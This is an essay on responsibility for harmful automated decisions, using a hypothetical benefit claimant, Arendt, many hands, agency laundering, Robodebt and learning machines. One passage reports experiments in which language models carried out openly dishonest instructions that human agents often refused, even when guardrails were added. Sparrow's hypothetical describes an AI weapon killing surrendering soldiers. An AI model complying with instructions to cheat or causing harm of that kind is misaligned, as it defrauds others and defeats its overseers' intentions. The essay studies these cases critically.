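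Arendt is writing about forgiveness for everyday trespasses, which people can't avoid when they constantly enter into new relationships. She points out that the Greek verbs in the Gospel passage she relies on are closer in meaning to "release" and "change one's mind" than to "forgive" and "repent". Vengeance predictably continues the chain of reactions to a trespass, whereas forgiveness breaks it and is never fully predictable. Punishment can also break the chain, so Arendt treats it as an alternative to forgiveness, not its opposite. She adds that people can't forgive what they can't punish. She was thinking of atrocities, but the same seems to be true of machines. Nothing anyone could do to the vendor's model would count as punishing it in a way that settled matters with Ana, and it would be just as odd for her to forgive it.

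If the city reverses its decision and pays the arrears, it still can't give Ana back the months when she had to borrow from her sister. The department head can apologise for those months and promise that staff will check lump payments from now on, and Ana can accept this or not. Software can't do anything comparable, and Herzog observes that algorithms can be as unpredictable as human action, but without promising and forgiveness to correct them. This gives some support to the earlier claim that answering for a decision involves making amends and making promises about the future. The claim applies best where people have to go on dealing with each other, as Ana and her city do. A customer who wants a refund from a shop she will never use again may not care about forgiving anyone.

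### The cog theory

In 1961 an Israeli court tried Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who had organised the deportation of Jews to the extermination camps. Arendt reported on the trial, and her book *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), whose subtitle included the phrase "the banality of evil", caused a furious controversy. In her 1964 essay, which was partly a reply, she discusses what she calls the cog theory, the idea that someone like Eichmann was only a small part of a machine.

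Arendt first concedes that the theory has a proper use. Political scientists who describe how a government works have to speak of officials as cogs and wheels, any of which could be replaced without changing the system. Every civil service makes the same assumption. Political scientists can ask whether the system is good or bad and whether it leaves citizens free, but personal responsibility is a marginal question for them. From this point of view, even the standard excuse of the defendants in the post-war trials is true: if they had not done it, somebody else could and would have.

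This point of view does not belong in a courtroom. Eichmann's defence predictably presented him as a tiny cog, while the prosecution, to Arendt's surprise, tried to present him as the biggest one. The judges rejected the whole notion. A court, she explains, tries a person with a name and a date and place of birth, not a system, a historical trend or an "ism". It asks whether this person committed the crime and why. A defendant's reply that anyone in the same position would have done it is irrelevant. If the court let defendants plead as representatives of a system, it would turn them into scapegoats. Eichmann seems to have wanted this, since he offered to hang himself in public and take everyone's sins upon himself.

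If a defendant insists that the system did it and that he was merely a cog, Arendt writes, the court will immediately ask, "And why, if you please, did you become a cog", or continue to be one? A defendant who wants to pass the responsibility on has to name other people, who then become possible co-defendants. The court may treat the system as a mitigating circumstance, as it may treat a thief's poverty, but not as an excuse for the crime.

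Political theorists have long classified governments by whether one person, a few, or many rule. Arendt defines bureaucracy as a system in which offices rule, and officials routinely pass responsibility along. She calls this "the rule of nobody" and thinks it is perhaps the cruellest form of rule for that reason. Later writers have applied the phrase to automated systems, including Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised debts against welfare recipients. Arendt still thought that bureaucracies contain responsible people, and that a forum such as a court can find them if it refuses to accept the system as an excuse.

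Arendt argues that an official may refuse orders because adults do not obey in the way that children do. A child who stops obeying is helpless, but when officials stop obeying, their ruler is helpless too, so what they call obedience is really support. She would therefore ask them "Why did you support?" rather than "Why did you obey?" She thinks the people who withdrew from public life under the Nazis, whom others called irresponsible, were the only ones who dared to judge for themselves. She doesn't demand heroism, and she accepts complete powerlessness as a valid excuse.

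Ana's caseworker has committed no crime, and it would be grotesque to treat the case as morally comparable to Arendt's example, but the same form of question applies. Ana can ask why the caseworker kept confirming results without reading the files. The caseworker might answer that there were eighty files a day and that the last person to complain lost their job. These are circumstances in Arendt's sense, and they give Ana reason to question whoever set the target of eighty as well.

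Eichmann could have refused his post, so the court could ask him why he became a cog. That question doesn't apply to the vendor's AI model, because people built it as a cog and installed it. Arendt thought the essential achievement of such trials was to turn a cog back into a person, which is impossible when the cog is a machine part. Anyone who wants an answer has to ask the people around the model why they put it there.

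### Guilt and political responsibility

Arendt insists that guilt and innocence make sense only when applied to individuals, so none of this makes everybody guilty. She recalls that after the war many Germans who had personally done nothing announced how guilty they felt, while hardly any of the criminals showed remorse. She calls this the height of moral confusion and thinks it helped the criminals, because "where all are guilty, no one is". Something similar can happen when people blame a harmful automated decision on society's faith in technology. They may be partly right, but blaming everyone makes it easier for whoever signed the contract to avoid blame.

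Political responsibility is different in that every government takes on responsibility for the deeds and misdeeds of its predecessors, and every nation for those of its past. Arendt quotes Napoleon, who said on taking power that he would assume responsibility for everything France had done since Louis the Saint. No one needs to feel guilty about these deeds, except metaphorically, but someone has to deal with them.

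In a later paper, "Collective Responsibility" (1968), Arendt set two conditions for responsibility of this kind. People must be responsible for something they did not do, and the reason must be that they belong to a group they cannot leave voluntarily. In her view, a political community is such a group and a business partnership is not. On a strict reading, a new department head who inherits the AI system from a predecessor falls outside this definition, since anyone can resign from a job. The first condition still fits well, because the new head did nothing to Ana and has no reason to feel guilty that she was refused, but has taken over an office that owes her a correction. If the new head learns of the fault and leaves the system running, that is a new deed, and the new head may be guilty of it.

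### Was Eichmann the man Arendt described?

Arendt portrayed Eichmann as a man who hardly thought about what he was doing, but historians have since challenged this portrait. In *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), the philosopher Bettina Stangneth argued from notes and recorded conversations from his years in hiding in Argentina that he had been a committed Nazi who was proud of his part in the murders. She concluded that the dutiful clerk Arendt saw in Jerusalem was largely a performance.

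Arendt claimed in her 1964 essay that very few people, even in the Third Reich, wholeheartedly agreed with the regime's late crimes, while a great many were willing to commit them. If Stangneth is right, Eichmann is no longer a good example of this historical claim. Anyone who compares an official clicking "confirm" to Eichmann to show where thoughtlessness leads is then relying on the weakest part of Arendt's account.

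The reply to the cog theory holds whether or not Eichmann really was a replaceable functionary, because even a real one would have to answer for what he did. Evidence that he was only pretending to be a cog in Jerusalem would, if anything, make the judges' refusal to listen to that defense look wiser.

### Can people own what they do not author?

Arendt's own theory raises a more serious difficulty. If nobody can predict or control the consequences of deeds, it is unclear in what sense deeds belong to anyone. Arendt writes that although people enter the world by acting and speaking, "nobody is the author or producer of his own life story". Somebody began the story and is its subject, both acting and suffering the results. But the story takes shape among many people with conflicting intentions, so action hardly ever achieves its purpose. In her view, only invented stories have authors, and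 philosophers who looked for a hidden author of history, from Plato's god who moves people like puppets to Adam Smith's "invisible hand", were treating a real story as if it were made up.

She therefore rules out owning a deed the way a carpenter owns a table, as a finished product that matches the maker's plan. People can still own a deed in the sense of "owning up" to it, by acknowledging that they began something even if they didn't determine how it ended.

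Garrath Williams defends a position close to this in *Disclosure and Responsibility in Arendt's The Human Condition* (2015). Critics such as George Kateb and Seyla Benhabib worried that Arendt cares too much about actors revealing themselves and too little about whether they act responsibly. Williams instead asks what people do when they try to avoid revealing themselves, and finds that they become irresponsible in recognisable ways.

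Some people try to control how they appear. Arendt thought the British prime minister Benjamin Disraeli played the Great Man so well that he came to believe in the part himself, and that the Russian revolutionaries imitated the French Revolution instead of responding to their own situation. Others try to cut their relations with the people they affect, so that it won't matter who they are. Williams's main example is the colonial administrators in Arendt's earlier book on totalitarianism, who ruled by secret decree. Many had integrity and took no bribes, but Arendt thought their aloofness was more dangerous than despotism, because even a despot who takes gifts has some link with his subjects. Williams sees milder versions of this in everyday politics, where people use their influence behind the scenes and keep "plausible deniability".

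Responsible actors, by contrast, let others see what they do and accept that others will judge it. They know that they are setting an example, though they can't know what it will be. Williams concludes that people can answer for their deeds only to the extent that others can see their conduct and they acknowledge it as their own initiative, without attributing it to orders or inevitability. On this reading, disclosure and responsibility are compatible, and neither requires control over the outcome. A department head who tells residents "I chose this system, and these were my reasons" meets the standard even if the system later fails in a way that no one expected, whereas one who announces that "the system has determined" the result does not meet it.

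I find no comparable help in Arendt for deciding how much somebody owes.

Williams quotes Arendt's remark that it is impossible to make an individual responsible for what results from action, and admits that readers have some textual grounds for thinking that the two ideas conflict. The reconciliation works for answerability, because people can explain what they started even if they didn't control how it ended. Liability is harder, because a court that awards damages has to decide who is liable for which consequences. Williams is also writing about political actors who choose to act in public, and the same standard does not easily apply to a junior official who never sought public attention.

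### Judgment and calculation

In "Lying in Politics" (1971), Arendt examined how officials reached decisions in the Pentagon Papers, a leaked secret history of American policy in Vietnam. These problem-solvers prided themselves on being rational, but she wrote that they "did not judge; they calculated". They assigned percentages to the risks and returns of each option, and as she read, she sometimes had the impression that someone had let a computer loose in Southeast Asia.

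Arendt used "judgment" to mean the ability to assess a particular case without simply placing it under a rule. Herzog explains that she drew on Kant's idea of an "enlarged mentality". People who judge imagine how the matter looks from other positions, and so get beyond their own point of view without claiming to have proved anything. The people who failed to do this in Vietnam were university-educated humans, so the contrast between judgment and calculation is not the same as the contrast between people and machines, although later writers often treat them as the same.

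Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, brought the contrast into the debate about AI in *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976). He had written ELIZA, an early program that imitated a therapist, and was shocked that people told it intimate details of their lives. Citing Arendt, he warned against reducing rationality to "logicality". Herzog reports that he thought people who treat every conflict as a technical problem end up denying that human interests and values can really conflict. For example, a more accurate score for each housing applicant won't resolve a city's conflict between saving money and housing everyone.

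Herzog's own essay compares algorithms with Arendt's three ideas of plurality, natality and judgment. On plurality, she argues that an algorithm treats people as a "what" and that more data only produces finer categories, a complaint similar to Susienka's about judging people by statistics. Algorithms also lack natality, since they work from past data on the assumption that old patterns will continue. Herzog doubts that an algorithm could have begun the shift from seeing drug addiction as a purely medical problem to considering its social causes. As for judgment, people can try to persuade one another, but it makes no sense to try to persuade an algorithm. They can only guess which inputs will produce the result they want.

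Herzog's argument is partly out of date because it relied on AI systems working only in narrow domains, as they did in 2021. Herzog argued that a recipe program could never realise that the guests would rather order pizza and talk about their relationship problems. Current language models move between subjects easily, and people often argue with them, sometimes successfully. But if Ana persuades the city's chatbot that her back pay was not a salary, she has changed the chatbot's output, and whether this changes the city's position depends on what the city has authorised the chatbot to do.

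Herzog's other concern has held up better. She describes officials who meet every day to share out cases until an allocation system replaces the meeting. The cases still get allocated, perhaps more efficiently, but the officials lose a chance to notice that a rule is doing harm. Herzog expects such losses to fall mainly on people in the middle and lower ranks and on those who depend on public services, since executives are unlikely to automate their own discussions. She thinks algorithms suit tasks where nobody disputes the goal and success is easy to recognise. For any other task, she suggests asking whether it requires attention to individuals, room to change direction, or debate about goals.

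Her comparison favours the human side, as she partly acknowledges, because she compares actual algorithms with an ideal of people deliberating as equals. *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, a review essay on two books about AI, similarly criticises the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's conception of judgment as "highly idealized". It adds that the worry about calculation displacing judgment is older than AI.

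Daniel Stader disputes the idea that calculation can displace judgment in *Algorithms Don't Have A Future* (2024), an article in *Philosophy & Technology*. Stader asks how one could replace the other if they are as different as Arendt and Weizenbaum say. An algorithm has no purpose until people give it one, and its output means nothing until somebody interprets it. People also build their judgments into it. A cook can follow the instruction to add a dash of salt, but whoever programs a baking machine has to decide exactly how much salt to add and when. For systems that learn from examples, people also have to decide which data to use, how to label it and what counts as success.

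After that, these decisions are fixed in the calculation. Stader therefore says that people can use the results only in a "prejudiced" way, in Arendt's sense of a prejudice as an old judgment carried along without being re-examined. This isn't necessarily a criticism, since nobody could get through a day without prejudices, but users need to know what they are relying on. Stader thinks disclosing the human judgments and data behind a system matters more than making every technical detail transparent.

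This account is more useful to Ana because it lets her question whoever chose the data and whoever decided that the results were good enough to use on applicants. But it doesn't remove Herzog's worry. A programmer's judgment from two years ago about applicants in general is not a judgment about Ana, and perhaps no one has looked at her case.

Not every feature of a system comes from a decision about that feature. If a programmer had written a rule that treats any payment as monthly income, Ana could ask the programmer to defend it. But the model may have learned the pattern from thousands of old files. Then the people who chose those files never considered how it should treat back pay. They can answer for choosing the files and for how they tested the result, but they can't give her a reason for counting her wages that way, because nobody had one.

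## How can an automated decision end up with no author?

Nobody decided to count Ana's back pay as monthly income, but she was refused because of what many people did. Someone chose the old files, an engineer trained the model on them, a tester approved the model, the department head bought it, and the caseworker clicked "confirm". Each can truthfully say that their small contribution would not have harmed Ana without the others.

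### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. He argued that because so many officials contribute to what a government does, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. He objected to blaming only the person at the top, who may not have been able to know about or change what happened. He also objected to blaming the whole body, because that ignores the difference between an official who pushed for a policy and one who fought it. Thompson preferred to ask whether each official's conduct made a difference to the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

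Sometimes outsiders can't discover who did what, but an investigator with access to the emails can find out. In other cases everyone's part is known, and nobody did anything bad enough to deserve much blame. Suppose the tester checked only ordinary wages, expecting caseworkers to catch unusual payments, while the caseworkers assumed that testing had covered them. Both assumptions might have been reasonable. Ana would then find, even in a complete record, only small faults behind a serious wrong.

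Helen Nissenbaum, the philosopher who proposed strict liability for software, listed many hands in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. She revisited the list with Cooper, Moss and colleagues in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). The analysis rests on Joel Feinberg's account of blame, on which people are blameworthy for a harm if they caused it by acting faultily. Many hands make it hard to see who caused the harm. The second barrier, "bugs", makes it hard to see that anyone acted faultily, because developers can present errors as an unavoidable feature of software. The third is blaming the computer when people should be looking for a moral agent. The fourth is ownership without liability. A software company keeps its rights in the product but uses the terms of service to disclaim responsibility for what the product does, so it may owe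 nothing even when it was clearly at fault.

Ana could meet all four of Nissenbaum's barriers in one afternoon. The caseworker tells her that the computer turned her down, the city tells her that several teams were involved, and the vendor replies that no system is perfect and that its contract excludes liability for losses like hers. Some of these people may be dodging her questions and others may be honestly puzzled, as Nissenbaum expected.

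Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning strengthens the barriers. A vendor may build on a model that another company trained with data that a third collected, so more people contribute to the result. Errors also become easier to excuse, because the maker of a model that is right 95% of the time can describe any mistake as one of the expected 5%. One partial remedy is to test for robustness, meaning whether a model behaves as expected under unusual or hostile conditions as well as normal ones. To run such tests, developers must state what they expect of the model, and other people can then judge a failure against that statement.

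They also point out that the person who has to answer need not be the person to blame. An institution can designate someone because of their rank, their wealth or their ability to explain. A city could therefore decide before the first refusal that the department head will answer for all of them. Ana would then get a reply even if asking Thompson's questions showed that nobody was seriously at fault.

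All of this can happen without AI. Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the responsibility gap attributed to new AI systems reduces to the problem of many hands and the older puzzle of how groups act. If that is right, what we already know about committees and ministries should apply fairly well to automated systems.

### Laundering and sinks

A committee can also help someone avoid giving reasons. In *The Responsibilities of Agents*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) imagine a university department whose chair wants to abolish the study of phlogiston and has the power to do it. To avoid angering the phlogiston specialists, the chair hands the matter to a committee whose members are already known to favour abolition. When the specialists complain, the chair says it was the committee's decision.

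The chair has laundered their agency, by mixing their own choice with a respectable process as a criminal mixes dirty cash with a shop's takings. A machine can take the committee's place. Suppose that Ana's department head wanted fewer people on housing benefit and bought the system because it refused so many. The definition has five conditions, which in this case would run:

1. The department head is morally responsible for decisions on housing benefit.
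2. The head ensures that the system has a causal part in those decisions.
3. The head presents the system's part as neutral, reliable or otherwise fit for the purpose.
4. By doing so, the head obscures how far their own choices caused the refusals.
5. As a result, the head fails to account adequately for the refusals.

The last condition separates laundering from ordinary delegation. In a variation, the chair also expects the committee to abolish phlogiston studies, but sets it up because they sincerely believe departments should govern themselves democratically. That chair owes colleagues an explanation for the committee and can give a true one. The first chair's explanation would be a cover story, and the specialists would not know what to ask. Rubel and colleagues consider this the deeper wrong because, even if phlogiston studies deserved to be abolished, the first chair has taken away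 other people's ability to demand the real reasons.

It is less clear how deliberate the hiding has to be. Their first real case is from 2017, when reporters from ProPublica, a news organisation, found that Facebook's automated system would sell advertising aimed at a category called "Jew hater", which had more than 2,200 members. The system suggested further categories to enlarge the audience, and Facebook approved the advertisement with minor changes. The company explained that algorithms had generated the categories from what users typed into their profiles. Sheryl Sandberg, its chief operating officer, said that it had never intended or anticipated such a use. Rubel and colleagues do not doubt this, but still call it a clear case of agency laundering. They note that Facebook wanted to sell advertising while paying as few people as possible to watch over it. That is a real fault, but a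 different one from the chair's sham. None of the five conditions includes an intention to hide anything, so a manager who sincerely overrates a system could perhaps meet them all, although the word "laundering" suggests something more calculated.

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist and writer Dan Davies offers a better term for arrangements that need no culprit. He calls them accountability sinks, structures that absorb the blame for a decision so that it reaches nobody. His typical case is an airline passenger whose flight has been cancelled. The passenger gets angry at a desk employee who has no power to change the policy, while the people who wrote it are elsewhere. A structure becomes a sink when the experience of the people a decision affects never reaches anyone who could change it. Davies proposes a rule of thumb that people can be accountable for a decision only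 to the extent that they can change it.

People may build a sink on purpose, for example by laundering, but many sinks come from ordinary good practice. A city that gives its caseworkers fixed rules to stop them favouring their friends also makes it harder for them to respond to Ana. Exposing a launderer's real reasons defeats the laundering, but a sink may have no hidden reasons to expose. Fixing a sink requires either giving someone near the desk the power to change a decision or getting complaints to someone who has that power.

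### Does delegating make people less honest?

Experiments that Nils Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025 bear on whether people take advantage of vague delegation. Participants saw a die roll and reported the result, earning more money for higher reports. Some reported for themselves, while others had a machine report for them and could instruct it in one of three ways. They could write explicit rules, such as what to report when the die shows a one. They could choose which set of other people's reports, more honest or less, the machine would learn from. Or they could set a goal by moving a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit.

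About 95% of the people who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules and about half of those who chose training data. When people only had to set a goal, between 12% and 16% stayed honest. The pattern held whether people had to delegate or chose to.

Someone who turns a dial towards profit can get the same result as someone who writes "if it shows one, report six", but never has to put the lie into words. In further experiments, participants gave written instructions to language models or to other people. They didn't always ask the machines to cheat more than they asked people to. But the machines were far more likely to carry out a fully dishonest instruction, which human agents often refused. Adding instructions as guardrails reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. An organisation that replaces clerks with machines may therefore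 lose some employees who would have refused to cheat.

The stakes were small and no participant had to face anyone they had cheated, so the honesty rates are weak evidence of how many managers would behave this way. Some participants may also have read a dial marked "profit" as permission. The experiments do support the idea that the form of an instruction matters, and an instruction to "reduce overpayments" is much closer to the dial than to the written rule. The experimenters could easily tell who was responsible, because they had recorded every setting and could match each false report to the participant who had asked for it.

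### Can responsibility fail to arise?

In a 2026 article in *AI and Ethics*, Åke Elden goes further than the writers on laundering and sinks. Elden argues that responsibility in automated organisations may never have come into existence, rather than being hidden or scattered. Responsibility, on this view, needs three conditions: discreteness, authorship and publicness. For Ana, that would mean that there was a distinct decision about her claim, that it was somebody's, and that other people could see and question it. The last two conditions recall Arendt's view that a deed needs a "who" and an audience.

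Four mechanisms erode these conditions, and each could occur in Ana's city. In the first, which Elden calls iterative output, the system would rescore every claimant each night, so there might be no single result that counted as the decision. With metric substitution, officials would discuss whether the department had met its target for error rates instead of whether Ana should have the money. Procedural diffusion would spread her case over so many steps that all anyone did was complete a step. Under temporal continuity, the process would keep running, with no moment at which somebody had to say yes or no.

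In the unrefereed working paper *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, Heilbrunn (2026) argues that organisations have become very good at auditability, or reconstructing how a decision came about, and worse at providing anyone who can answer for it. A hiring process may record a timestamp at every stage and still produce no one who will defend the rejection. The distinction between auditing a decision and answering for it is sound. Heilbrunn also thinks that finding someone to answer becomes harder as organisations improve their audits, but supports this only with invented examples.

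One way to test whether responsibility never arose or is merely hard to find is to give a capable investigator all the records. If the investigator finds people who knew at the time what was wrong and could have acted, responsibility was there all along. Elden's description looks more accurate if the records show only people who did small things reasonably.

Even in the second case, somebody set up the nightly rescoring and decided that no official would look at the results. Those were distinct decisions by identifiable people, who can answer for having built a process in which nobody decides. Elden's argument is therefore more convincing about the individual refusal than about the system that issued it. An investigator could find out who set up the system without learning whether anyone had ever decided about Ana.

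### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, officially called Online Compliance Intervention and commonly known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments that it thought people had received by under-reporting their wages. The scheme's central calculation was a division by 26, and it used no machine learning.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the procedure. The Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it evenly across 26 fortnights. It compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. Where the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had hidden income and invited them to prove otherwise. If they could not, it demanded repayment.

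The inference is wrong for anyone whose income is uneven. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and lived on benefits for the other half, would have a tax record showing A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would then assume they had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight for which they had truthfully reported earning nothing, and calculate a debt. To disprove the debt, they might need old payslips, since the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year. Before Robodebt, officials had often checked with the employer themselves.

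The Robodebt scheme wrongfully took about A$721 million from around 400,000 people, according to SBS's *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog*. When the Federal Court approved a first settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful claims at A$1.76 billion or more, against about 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 had paid A$751 million. The scheme was also linked to a number of suicides, according to Canberra Daily.

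Before the scheme began, some officials had reason to think that averaging was unlawful. In 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was in charge of welfare policy, had legal advice that calculating entitlements from averages might be inconsistent with the legislation. On 20 February 2015 Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, authorised further work on the proposal. On 25 March a cabinet committee approved it as part of a budget proposal, one of 51 from the same portfolio. The document given to the ministers mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

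By the end of 2016, critics were publicly questioning the scheme's accuracy and legality, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. Officials gave the Ombudsman the 2014 advice together with newer, more favourable advice from 2017. They falsely said that the proposal had changed since 2014, and withheld the instructions behind the 2014 advice, which would have shown that it hadn't. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The department, which had paused the scheme in January, resumed it and could now cite the Ombudsman's conclusion to anyone who doubted its legality.

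Individual appeals did little to stop it. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that an averaged debt had no legal basis. The department did not appeal to a higher body, and the tribunal did not publish rulings at Carney's level. The person who had appealed won, but letters kept going out to everyone else. The government began to wind the scheme down only in September 2019, when the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging did not comply with the legislation. It later cancelled the debts and promised refunds.

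After a change of government, a Royal Commission with powers to compel evidence investigated Robodebt under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. In her July 2023 report, she called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in The New Daily, 2023). Holmes found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had known about both the averaging and the legal advice, and had been central to wording the proposal that omitted them. She found that Kathryn Campbell, the department's head, had known the proposal was misleading and kept silent, and that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled. In her view, Serena Wilson and Catherine Halbert, of Social Services, had knowingly misled the Ombudsman or acted in a way that had that effect.

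Holmes put her recommendations for legal action in a sealed chapter and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In June 2024 the commission declined to investigate because, according to The New Daily's *Anti-corruption watchdog won’t pursue robodebt referrals* (2024), it thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence. The commission reversed its decision after criticism of how its commissioner had handled a conflict of interest with one of the six, and a deputy led the investigation instead.

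In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the cabinet submission, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Campbell, Halbert and Morrison, of corrupt conduct. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reported that the Commission blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to see that the advice was misleading. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) took this as a rejection of Holmes's findings.

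The consequences for individuals were modest. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that twelve current and former officials, including Campbell, had together broken the service's code of conduct 97 times. Some who still worked there were reprimanded, fined or demoted, but nobody could impose these penalties on people who had left. The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. Its findings were made on the balance of probabilities, while a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt and could not hear key admissions from the investigation. A forum that can make people talk may have to give up the use of what they say, so in Bovens's terms, some of what made the information phase go well also limited the consequences.

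The state paid far more than any official did, with money from taxpayers who included some of the victims. On top of the refunds, it agreed to pay A$112 million in a 2021 settlement. It agreed to pay a further A$475 million in September 2025, after the Royal Commission's evidence led the claimants to reopen the case. This is what Bovens calls corporate accountability, and for most victims it was probably the form that helped most.

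Naming Withnell, Wilson and the others comes close to refuting Elden for the scheme as a whole. The approvals have dates, the proposal had drafters, and people left out written legal advice that they could have heeded. Publicness failed because officials misled a cabinet committee and an ombudsman, which is a way to avoid accountability that doesn't depend on automation. This doesn't fit the definition of agency laundering especially well either, because at that stage the officials were hiding the calculation rather than hiding behind it. Nor does the case support Heilbrunn's paradox, since the investigators relied on thousands of documents to work out who had known what.

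The findings against Withnell and Wilson rest on what they knew and said at the time. This weakens the objection that investigators always find authors because finding them is their job, and that hindsight makes a muddle look like a plot. The objection does have some support. Holmes herself found it "remarkably difficult to get any kind of consistent answer", as The Point (2026) quotes her report. Priergaard, in *Not my debt*, traces the scheme to officials who kept extending existing compliance policies under budget rules and a split between policy and delivery that long predated 2015. Income averaging was itself an old practice. This history sounds much like Elden's temporal continuity.

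The findings also don't cover the harm to welfare recipients. The anti-corruption commission found two people corrupt for misleading other officials, not for sending anyone a false debt. A critic quoted by The Point complained that "the architects of Robodebt are still sitting pretty". Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Public Responsibility*, suggests a way to address this harm without finding more individuals at fault. She applies a theory of corporate fault called systems intentionality to Robodebt, inferring an organisation's state of mind from the systems it adopts and runs. On this approach, a department that keeps demanding money on the basis of an average while complaints pile up shows a culpable mindset, even if every official pleads ignorance. Bant offers this as a thought experiment. It would make the state answerable as a body, but it would not identify which official a claimant should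 question.

Elden's account holds up better for individual letters. For many of the debts, no official judged that this particular person had hidden income. The department could use its records to trace how the figure was calculated, but not to identify who had believed it. The scheme's designers can answer for the fact that nobody made that judgment, and this is arguably the worst thing they have to answer for, but answering for it does not give a reason why the person owed the money.

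Robodebt was also unusually easy to investigate. People had written down the averaging rule, lawyers could assess it in advance, and their assessment survived in the files. A Royal Commission in Ana's city might find no written rule about back pay and no warning about one.

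## Is anyone to blame when nobody could foresee what the AI did?

The officials whom investigators blamed for Robodebt had known about the averaging and the legal advice. Blame is harder to justify when nobody knew, because it requires both control and knowledge, two conditions that go back to Aristotle. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who injects a drug that the manufacturer mislabelled lacks knowledge, so neither is to blame. Ignorance doesn't excuse people who ought to have known better, so a nurse who never read the label would still be to blame.

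### Machines that learn

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines break both conditions. He begins with ordinary machines. The operator can learn from the manual what such a machine will do, and this transfers control from the maker to the operator. Candles have an unwritten manual. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down the house is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

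Sometimes nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Matthias describes a NASA technician who steers a Mars vehicle by radio, through a sandstorm and with a 20-minute delay, and loses it in a hole. He then imagines that the vehicle steers itself, judging the ground from pictures it has stored since landing. If it falls into a hole, no command from the operator caused the fall, and the programmer can say the algorithm was suitable and worked as intended. He gives similar examples of a lift that adapts to traffic and strands an executive on the 34th floor, and a robot pet that learns to save its battery by galloping and runs into a child.

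His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it.
2. A learning machine follows patterns that it has acquired from data or experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. People often can't regain control by supervising the machine, because it works too fast, uses information they lack, or operates where no expert is available.
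4. Such machines will sometimes do harm, since learning by trial and error involves errors.
5. So there will be harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias adds that society will not give these machines up, because simpler programs can't handle tasks such as traffic control or medical diagnosis.

Premise 2 can hold even if the machine stops learning before it is used. Ana's system may not have changed since the vendor trained it, yet nobody could have told from its weights that it would mistake back pay for a salary. But whether the premise holds depends on how precisely people must be able to predict a harm to be blamed for it. In a footnote, Matthias dismisses the reply that makers can predict errors statistically, because a statistic can't guarantee that no errors will occur. People can, however, be to blame for harms they could foresee only as a probability.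 If a drug damages the liver of one patient in a thousand, a doctor who doesn't order blood tests is at fault, even though she can't tell which patient will be harmed. Matthias partly concedes this when he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without advertising the danger.

He also ignores a distinction in his own definition of responsibility. He writes that when we judge people responsible, we mean either that they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or that they are fair targets of attitudes such as resentment. He then applies the control condition to both, which is plausible for resentment but much less so for explanation. The lift's manufacturer can explain why it sold a lift that learns, whether or not it could have predicted the executive's half-hour wait.

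### War crimes and the wish to punish

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to weapons. In his example, an aircraft directed by an AI system bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The system is working properly and has full information, and it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should stand trial instead.

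The programmers deserve blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army about the system's limits, and a system that learns may make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He accepts that the commanding officer is responsible when a weapon is merely unpredictable, because an officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence the outcome without determining it, and Sparrow thinks it eventually becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible. He rules out holding the machine responsible because it can't suffer and so can't be punished.

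Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are not fully under their commanders' control but are too young to be responsible for killing. He thinks a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. Using these weapons is therefore unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer who would take the blame.

Sparrow's comparison with children may count against him. Most people would blame a commander who sent armed children into a village, even if the commander could not control each child. Sparrow could reply that the commander is guilty of using children, but that nobody is responsible for the killings themselves. This reply works better for punishment than for his other concern, that grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. An officer could at least tell them why the army sent that weapon, though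 not why the weapon bombed those men.

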